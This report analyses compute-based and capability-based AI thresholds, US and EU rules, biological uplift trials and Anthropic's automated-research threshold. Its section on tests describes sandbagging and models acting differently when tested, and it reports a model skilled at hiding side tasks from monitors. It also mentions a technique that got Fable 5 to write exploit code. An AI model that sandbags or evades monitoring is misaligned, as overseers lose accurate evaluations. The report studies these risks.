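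Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the higher threshold or learning that they will. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, but developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU also uses compute to decide when someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the usual test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model, that would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes a tiny fraction of that, so this test would miss one of the most worrying modifications.

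California's law covers catastrophic risks, which the National Law Review describes as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to the California Legislature. Internal use matters because a model could speed up a company's AI research long before the public can use it.

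New York amended its AI safety law, the RAISE Act, before it took effect. The original version covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, mostly follows California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

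### When compute is a poor guide to capability

Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in a little over two years.

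The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, because only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are active for any one token. That is a third of the EU's threshold and less than a tenth of what Llama 3.1 405B used, yet in DeepSeek's own tests it beat Llama on most benchmarks. The Commission can change the EU's threshold as methods improve. In California, a state department reviews the definitions every year but can only recommend changes.

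None of these thresholds counts the compute a model uses after deployment, which can greatly affect what it can do. With the standard harness, Astra scored more than three times as high on the ARC-AGI-3 games at maximum reasoning effort as at low effort, although its training compute was the same.

Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of text. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²³ operations in total. A 30-billion-parameter model then trains on that text and nine trillion other tokens, which takes another 1.8 × 10²⁴. The EU counts the compute used to generate training data, but the total is only 2.6 × 10²⁴, about a quarter of its threshold. The small model probably won't match the large one at everything, but it might have a particular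 dangerous skill.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b outscored human experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, but its training compute was probably well below the EU's threshold. Training took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, which at typical efficiency is roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations. California's threshold is more than 30 times that amount.

These failures matter less if compute only decides which models get a closer look. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend using compute as a first filter and then testing the model to determine what safeguards it needs. The EU's system comes close to this, because a model can be exempt above the threshold or designated below it. California and New York have no similar way to cover a dangerous model below their thresholds.

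### Case-by-case decisions in Washington

The federal government chose to measure a dangerous ability directly. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Donald Trump told officials to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses the results to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing.

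This test-based threshold avoids many of the problems with compute thresholds, since a small, efficient model could still cross it by doing well on the tests. But it covers only one kind of danger, and developers can't see exactly where it is set.

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government went much further and used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from two of the company's models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and had released Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, to trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon had then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no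 specific details of the security concern.

Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. It trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The technique probably did not reveal any unusual danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the test is easy to repeat. If the result is right, the government withdrew a model for doing something that weaker models on the market could also do.

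OpenAI soon faced similar pressure. On 26 June, at the government's request, it released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. Axios reported on 8 July that officials had approved a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The think tank is a frequent critic of Trump, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the result as involuntary licensing. Just Security points out that a real licensing system would need a basis in statute, and the executive order doesn't cite one.

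The government finished its voluntary framework in August but didn't publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) said in October that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argues that Congress needs the full text to write good laws. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that a developer would have to limit its own staff's access to a model during the government's review, which would fill a gap in rules that apply only at release.

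Officials who judge models case by case can respond within days to what a model actually does, which a compute threshold doesn't allow. But companies can't plan for a rule they haven't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether officials are applying it fairly. According to PYMNTS, Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

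On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
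3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks it.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole process.

None of these terms sets a level of compute or ability at which a company must do more. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but called it only "a start".

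The accord's title is also misleading. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage, so the accord is about AI in general rather than systems far better than the best people.

### Proposals to stop before AGI or superintelligence

The laws and the accord all let companies keep building more capable systems. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, argues that they should stop. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) uses AGI to mean "autonomous general intelligence", a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre believes this combination would let AI replace people and escape their control, and that systems lacking at least one of the three are much safer.

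The proposal's rules become stricter as a system gains more of these properties.

| System | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Weak in all three | No special rules |
| Strong in one | Rules that depend on how people use it |
| Strong in two | Registration before training; a safety case and independent audits before release |
| Strong in all three | Official approval before training; a safety case guaranteeing that the risk of major harm is low before release |
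| Strong in all three and above the compute cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

The cap is 10²⁷ operations for training, ten times California's threshold, or 10²⁰ operations a second while running. A system strong in all three but below the cap would be legal in principle. Probably no developer could give the required guarantee today, so in practice this would be close to a ban.

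AlphaFold, which is excellent at one task, would face few restrictions. A chatbot with broad knowledge that only answered questions would be strong in two of the three, so it would need a safety case. The agents of late 2026 are harder to place because they can work for hours without supervision on many kinds of task but still do worse than professionals at much paid work. Regulators might have to withdraw existing products as well as block future ones.

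The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The Statement would allow much more development than Aguirre's proposal. For example, a machine that matched typical people at every cognitive task could be legal under the Statement but not under Aguirre's proposal.

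### Could a ban work?

Such a ban would be hard to verify, because an inspector can count the chips in a data centre but can't tell by looking at it how autonomous or general an AI system is. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treats the technology for checking international limits on AI as something a project would still have to develop.

Aguirre proposes verifying compute instead. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, and the chips could report their location or stop working without a valid permit. Large training runs are also hard to hide. 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would need about 116 days to reach 10²⁷ operations and would draw more than 100 megawatts throughout.

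This is a good reply for the largest projects in the near future. But a cap on compute has the same weaknesses as the existing laws. If efficiency keeps improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, in a little over two years a run of 10²⁷ operations could produce what takes 10²⁸ today. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap, and smaller runs are harder to detect.

Critics also doubt that tools would remain tools. A program can turn a chatbot into a simple agent by carrying out the actions the chatbot suggests and sending back the results. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that competition will push people to do this, because a system that acts on its own is faster and cheaper than one that waits for a person's approval.

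Aguirre would therefore apply the rules to the whole system rather than just the model. Under this proposal, anyone who builds or deploys a system that is strong in all three would be strictly liable for the harm it causes, while developers of weaker or narrower systems would face lighter liability. Strict liability would give a large company a strong reason not to sell an autonomous version of its chatbot. It would do much less to deter someone who downloads a model and assembles an agent at home, so a ban might also have to restrict which models developers can release for download.

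A ban could also deprive people of the benefits of more capable AI, such as new medicines. Aguirre replies that powerful tools could provide most of these benefits, and AlphaFold shows that a narrow system can be extremely useful to science. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the Statement, described it as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

Aguirre's scheme would allow a highly capable system that designs drugs under a scientist's direction, though the system would need a safety case if it were also general. The scheme would mostly rule out AI that does whole jobs without supervision. People would lose fairly little under it if AI's main benefits come from better answers, but a great deal if they come from millions of automated researchers finding cures much faster.

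## How do evaluators decide whether a model has crossed a threshold?

An auditor with the right records can check whether a model exceeded a compute threshold. A capability threshold is harder to check because it describes harm that a model could help people cause, such as an epidemic, and evaluators cannot test this directly. Instead, they give the model safer tasks and infer from the results whether it could help people cause the real harm.

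Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while human experts average about 22%. Concluding from the model's score that it could help a science graduate make a biological weapon requires at least four assumptions.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The score shows the most the model can do | The testers gave it poor instructions or too few tools, or the model held back |
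| A model that passes the test can do the real work | The test has clear questions and answers, and the work often has neither |
| The model's ability carries over to the person using it | A novice doesn't know what to ask or which answers are wrong |
| The person can then cause the harm | They still lack materials, money, time or manual skill |

If the first assumption fails, the model is more capable than its score indicates, but if one of the others fails, it is usually less dangerous than it looks.

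### Ruling out and ruling in

Evaluators can use an easy test to rule out a dangerous ability. A model that can't answer basic questions about viruses, for example, can't guide a graduate through growing one. But passing the test doesn't show that the model has the ability. That requires evidence much closer to the harm, such as novices completing far more laboratory work with the model than without it.

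A wide range of results falls between the two and settles nothing, and company policies rarely specify which scores would. In a 2025 comparison of these policies, the Future of Life Institute found no clear link between Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds and particular tests or scores. Elon Musk's company xAI did set numerical limits, requiring its models to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Anyone with the questions can check that, but it measures how often a model refuses rather than what it knows, so a very dangerous model could pass by refusing nearly everything.

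When evidence is inconclusive, a policy needs a rule about who has to prove what. In 2025, Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards unless the company had determined that a model was far enough below a threshold, as Anthropic explained when it first applied the rule.

### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, was far enough below the biological threshold to need only Anthropic's basic protections. But it did better than earlier models on some weapons-related tests, so the company began preparing ASL-3 safeguards for its next model.

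That model, Claude Opus 4, did clearly better on several of the tests. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that some outside testers found it "qualitatively" different from any model they had tried. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* adds that Anthropic's Jared Kaplan told TIME the model was better than earlier ones at advising novices on producing biological weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, so it released the model with ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025.

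The same tests showed that Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model released alongside Opus 4, was well below the threshold. Anthropic also ruled out that Opus 4 needed ASL-4, the next level of safeguards. The tests could therefore show that a model was well below a threshold, but not which side of it a nearby model was on.

Anthropic said it acted early because it wanted the safeguards ready before it needed them and expected the first version to have faults that only practice would reveal. It kept the option of removing them if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

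Further study didn't settle the question. In February 2026 Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of its quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them wasn't enough to argue that the risk was high. Better evidence took so long to gather that more powerful models were available by the time a study ended. In September, 16 months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic was still "conservatively" treating much stronger models as over the threshold, and said it was hard to be fully confident that they were.

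### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, give others only the internet, and see who gets further in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biology-related fields, so they were fairly similar to the people described in Anthropic's threshold for non-novel weapons.

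The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual biological filters. Over eight weeks, the participants could attend 39 sessions of four hours each. They had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together they stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

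Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

A simplified example shows why the interval is so wide. Suppose each group has 76 people, and 10% of those with AI finish compared with 5% of those without. The standard error of the difference is:

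$$\sqrt{\frac{0.05\times 0.95}{76}+\frac{0.10\times 0.90}{76}}\approx 0.043$$

The 95% interval for the 5-point difference runs from roughly −3 to +13 percentage points. Because the interval includes zero, the researchers would report no significant difference, even though the completion rate had doubled. They would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 5% to 10%.

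Hong and colleagues expected completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The work turned out to be much harder than they or the forecasters they surveyed had expected, so the trial was weaker than planned. They estimated that it had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### What the novices got from AI

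Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. About 69% of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates just missed statistical significance across all participants, but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. The AI group also got further through the work, with a higher share of people reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

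After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This is probably the trial's most useful figure, because it makes a very large average effect unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models but doesn't rule out one large enough to matter.

These models did well on written biology tests but had only a small effect in the laboratory, perhaps partly because they often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which novices would have struggled to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it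 was less helpful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways, because participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials without attracting attention or combine the tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because they could work only during the sessions and couldn't ask anyone for help. A determined attacker could spend years on the problem, and would probably learn to use the models better than volunteers with four hours of training.

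In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) say they think evaluators place too much weight on manual skills that people supposedly can't learn from text. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. One case can't show how often novices succeed, and making explosives is different from making viruses. But the trial gives their argument some support. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

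The results were also almost six months old when the paper appeared on 18 February 2026, since the laboratory work had ended on 22 August 2025. Participants had GPT-5 for only the last two weeks, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 the same month as the paper. The trial is therefore good evidence that written tests were poor predictors of practical help in 2025, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

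### Getting the best out of a model

A test can rule out an ability only if testers have drawn out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. In April 2026, Anthropic tested versions of Claude Mythos Preview trained without the usual refusals, gave them search tools and specialised software, let them reason at length, and rewrote the instructions after studying failures. It then reported the highest score from any version, but acknowledged that late in the process it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

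Removing a model's refusals has side effects. The version of Mythos 5.1 with refusals removed still occasionally refused or underperformed on biological tasks, and Anthropic suspects that its scientific judgment was somewhat worse than the released model's. Experts used that version to look for dangerous abilities, so some of the weaknesses they reported may have come from the way Anthropic prepared the model for testing.

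Test results also depend on time and money. In one test, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use to predict how well RNA sequences would perform and to design better ones. On the prediction task, its average score beat 90% of the 57 skilled people who had taken the test. Anthropic then allowed 24 hours and twice as much text, and supplied eight earlier attempts by another model to learn from. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. A well-funded team could spend far more, so a low score after two hours would be weak evidence of what the team could achieve.

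Better elicitation can't solve the problem in a trial like the one with novices, because the user's skill is part of what researchers are measuring. If researchers teach the volunteers to use AI expertly, the trial measures what well-trained attackers could do, rather than typical ones. A threshold based on what a novice could do therefore has to specify how much practice the novice has had with AI.

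### When a model recognises a test

When evaluators try to elicit a model's abilities, they assume that it isn't failing on purpose. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would make tests of its propensities misleading. It might also hide an ability by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging mainly makes it harder to rule out an ability, since success at a task still shows that the model can do it.

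Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. However, the model was among the best the company had tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing side tasks without detection. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes that finding less reassuring.

Testers can make tests look more like real work, compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use, and examine its internal activity for signs that it has recognised a test. They can also train the model on the task, since a model that is holding back may improve unusually fast. None of these methods can yet guarantee that a failed test reflects a real lack of ability, so a developer who wants to rule out an ability needs more than one of them.

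### When tests run out

A test is saturated once models do so well on it that their scores no longer separate a safe model from a dangerous one. Anthropic considers a score on the Virology Capabilities Test notable if it matches the experts' average, and the company's recent models score more than twice that. Small differences between these models' scores mean very little. When Anthropic updated the software that runs the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order.

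Other tests haven't become too easy but have lost their value because evaluators doubt the scoring. One measures whether a model can design DNA that would get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens. This offers little reassurance because Anthropic thinks the automatic grader may reject designs that would work and accept some that wouldn't. Anthropic plans to drop the test.

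When tests fail in these ways, companies turn to experts. Specialists rated the help they got from Mythos 5.1 from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for insights that only a world-leading expert could provide. Two chemists gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it a 0. The mean of their ratings is 2, which none of them gave, and the median is 3, which doesn't reflect the 0. The biologists' median was 2. Nobody gave a 4, which supports Anthropic's conclusion that the model can't replace the rare specialists described in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons.

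An exercise on defending crops against an engineered disease was less reassuring. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan a defence. The two teams with plant-disease specialists scored slightly higher than the three without, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups apart, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organisers that AI had largely closed the gap in expertise, but still judged Mythos 5.1 below the threshold because the model rarely produced new ideas, accepted weak plans until challenged, and made mistakes that only experts would catch. That judgment is reasonable, but someone else could reach the opposite one from the same evidence.

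The wording of the threshold has also changed. In April 2026 it covered models that could "significantly help" capable groups make novel weapons. Anthropic admitted that, read very literally, this already applied to many models because they made people more productive, and said it would probably revise the text. In June Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but was still below the threshold. It called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. The current text requires a model to replace a scarce specialist. This is probably closer to what Anthropic originally meant, but when a company rewords a threshold as its models approach it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has clarified the threshold or raised it.

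Mythos 5.2 raised the estimates again in November. Graders estimated that people without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce what teams had done with it in 16 hours, compared with 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. No team's plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model was below the threshold but asked what result would have put it above. Mowshowitz also doubted that this method would predict a sudden jump in capability.

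Expert judgment is also replacing measurement outside biology. The staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research covered only 16 people. Anthropic relied on it because its models had saturated most of the relevant tests, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all agreed that a model couldn't do their work, as many as 17% of a large staff could still disagree, at the 95% confidence level. The employees might also all be wrong in the same way.

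### The costs of a false alarm and a missed crossing

Evaluators can rarely be certain, so they have to weigh the risk that a company restricts a model that hasn't crossed the threshold against the risk that it releases a dangerous model without adequate safeguards.

False alarms mostly hurt legitimate users. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Fable 5's safeguards, which passed some requests to a weaker model, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions but sometimes caught harmless requests. If a filter triggers in 4% of a million sessions, and only 100 of those 40,000 are dangerous, it interrupts 39,900 harmless ones. False alarms also affect some users more than others. In *Do something interesting with Fable 5.2*, Turner (2026) warned that anyone doing real biological work would probably run into the model's safeguards. Biomedical organisations can apply to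 use Mythos 5.2, which has fewer restrictions (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but applying takes time.

If evaluators miss that a model has crossed a threshold, people could die, and the company can't fully undo the mistake. It can add filters to a model on its own servers, but it can't take back advice the model has already given or recover copies that people have downloaded or stolen. The public would suffer most of the harm from a missed crossing, while the company bears much of the harm from a false alarm, through lost sales and annoyed customers. That gives companies a reason to accept too many missed crossings.

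If *p* is the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, *M* the cost of missing this and *F* the cost of a false alarm, stricter safeguards are worthwhile when:

$$pM>(1-p)F,\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p>\frac{F}{F+M}$$

If a missed crossing would be 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, a company should act when the probability that the model has crossed the threshold exceeds 1%. If it would be only three times as harmful, the figure rises to 25%. Both figures assume that the safeguards would prevent the harm. Nobody can calculate *M* precisely for a pandemic, but it is plainly enormous compared with the burden of adding a filter. Anthropic therefore didn't need to show that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold to justify adding safeguards. Halting development costs a company far more than adding a filter does, so ambiguous evidence makes a weaker case for a halt.

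### Four ways to act under uncertainty

Evaluators can use a safety margin. Google's alert thresholds provide one, and the EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for one. The size of the margin is hard to set because nobody knows how far a score of 58% on a virology test is from the ability to cause an epidemic. Anthropic partly avoids this problem by building the margin into its safeguards. It judged Mythos 5 and 5.1 to be below its threshold for novel weapons, but restricted their use in biology more than it restricted Opus 5's.

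Precautionary activation, as with Opus 4, goes further because it lets a company apply safeguards without settling whether the model has crossed the threshold. This is probably the best approach when the safeguards add little burden. But it reduces the pressure to find out, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed a threshold if the matching safeguards are already in place. The safeguards can also miss some conversations. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters introduced in May 2025 didn't run on contractors' conversations until April 2026.

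Outside evaluators are more useful when a decision rests on judgment, because they have less reason to favour a release. To judge well, they need access to unpublished evidence. METR saw non-public material when it examined Anthropic's February report on automated research. It published two reviews, one of the version it first received and one that took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see which arguments had needed work. Even with deep access, outside evaluators are limited by the evidence that exists. If a company has only a survey of 16 people, they can point out the weakness but still have to make their own judgment.

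Evidence from real use avoids the artificial conditions of a test. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* describes researchers using the models to develop such weapons, a much stronger claim than Anthropic's.

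The cases suggest that thresholds based on novices cover only part of the danger, because trained scientists may seek help too. The cases don't show how much the model helped, since nobody knows what the same scientists would have managed without it. Anthropic could also report only the users it caught, so the cases don't show how many it missed.

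## Did Anthropic cross its threshold for automating AI research?

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told US regulators that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that automates AI research. A day earlier it had published a report concluding that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet that threshold. Both statements can be true, because a company can meet the threshold through either what its models can do or how fast they are improving.

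The public can check only part of the evidence, because Anthropic withheld most of what its outside reviewers found most useful. The published part suggests that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled by October, with a wide margin of error.

### Two ways to meet the threshold

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research to its policy in October 2024 and has reworded it several times since. Under version 3.4, from July 2026, Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two situations:

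1. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
2. It observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

A model could pass the replacement test before anyone put it to work, because that test concerns ability. The pace test concerns results and has four conditions. Progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. It also has to be twice the fastest pace that Anthropic has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. More staff or more chips can't be the main explanation. Finally, the trend has to seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

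The July revision clarified that AI wouldn't cross the threshold by only keeping progress at its old pace, even if progress would otherwise have slowed to half that pace because good ideas had become harder to find. AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without it, but Anthropic wants to catch the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the making of better AI. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

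### Why doubling the pace turns 9 into 81

Anthropic defines double the rate of progress as two years' worth of progress in one year. Its example uses effective compute. If a company's training compute triples in a year and better methods make each unit of compute three times as useful, its effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9), so a company that doubled its pace would achieve an 81-fold increase in one year, not an 18-fold one.

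Doubling the researchers' productivity would achieve much less, because researchers are only one of the things that progress depends on. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the steps. If training compute still grows threefold, better methods have to supply the rest of the 81, which is a factor of 27. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, methods have to improve three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and AI doesn't supply more of that. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the pace at which methods improve follows the square root of the speed-up in labour:

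$$\text{pace of better methods}\propto\sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{computing power for experiments}}$$

Tripling that pace without extra computing power for experiments takes nine times as much labour. The table applies the same assumptions to smaller speed-ups.

| Speed-up in researchers' labour | Pace of better methods | Overall pace | Effective scale-up in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 9-fold |
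| 2 times | 1.4 | 1.2 | about 14-fold |
| 4 times | 2 | 1.5 | 27-fold |
| 9 times | 3 | 2 | 81-fold |

On these assumptions, a company whose researchers became twice as productive would speed up overall progress by only about a fifth. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra estimates that labour would have to speed up four to nine times to double the pace of progress. Cotra's rough guess for the present is ten times, because researchers also use up the easier ideas after several months of faster progress. Cotra compares this to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which is different from giving each researcher a team of ten assistants.

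Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times from internal models, which fits Cotra's guess well but is only weak support for it. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February argument about automated research, it cited its own earlier work on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions.

### The index behind the estimates

To tell whether progress has doubled, someone first has to measure it. Most benchmarks become saturated too quickly to track progress over several years. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In simplified form, the expected score of a model with capability *C* on a benchmark with difficulty *D* is:

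$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}$$

Here *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models don't all have to take the same tests. If a 2025 model took an easy mathematics test that a 2024 model also took, and a hard one that a 2026 model also took, its two results link the tests, so all three models can be placed on one scale.

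The scale has no natural unit. Epoch AI gives the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130. The October 2024 version scores 134.3, with a range of 129.9 to 138.7. The best score rose by about 14 points a year between September 2024 and September 2026, so that range covers more than seven months of progress. A measurement of acceleration is even less certain, because it compares two slopes, each drawn through scores this uncertain.

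Anthropic's own version of the index, which METR calls AECI, includes models that the company hasn't released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks these models rule out the possibility that Anthropic made one big jump with its Mythos model and otherwise kept to its old pace. He says someone could argue for that possibility from the public models alone.

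Whether faster progress is a one-time jump or a lasting change matters for the threshold. Suppose a company normally gains 14 points a year and one lucky discovery adds another 13. It gains 27 points that year, 1.9 times the usual amount, but the next year it may gain 14 again. Only a lasting change would make further acceleration likely.

A new way of training models can also steepen the line without automated research. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, including the ECI, apparently because of reasoning models. METR's baseline runs from March 2024 to October 2025, so it already includes the first reasoning models, which makes this less of a problem for METR's estimate.

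### Anthropic's answer in August

Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August was its last full public statement before the dispute. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its main software. Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It rated the risk from automated research as low. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, because models had saturated the best tests of research tasks.

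The version Anthropic gave to METR was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

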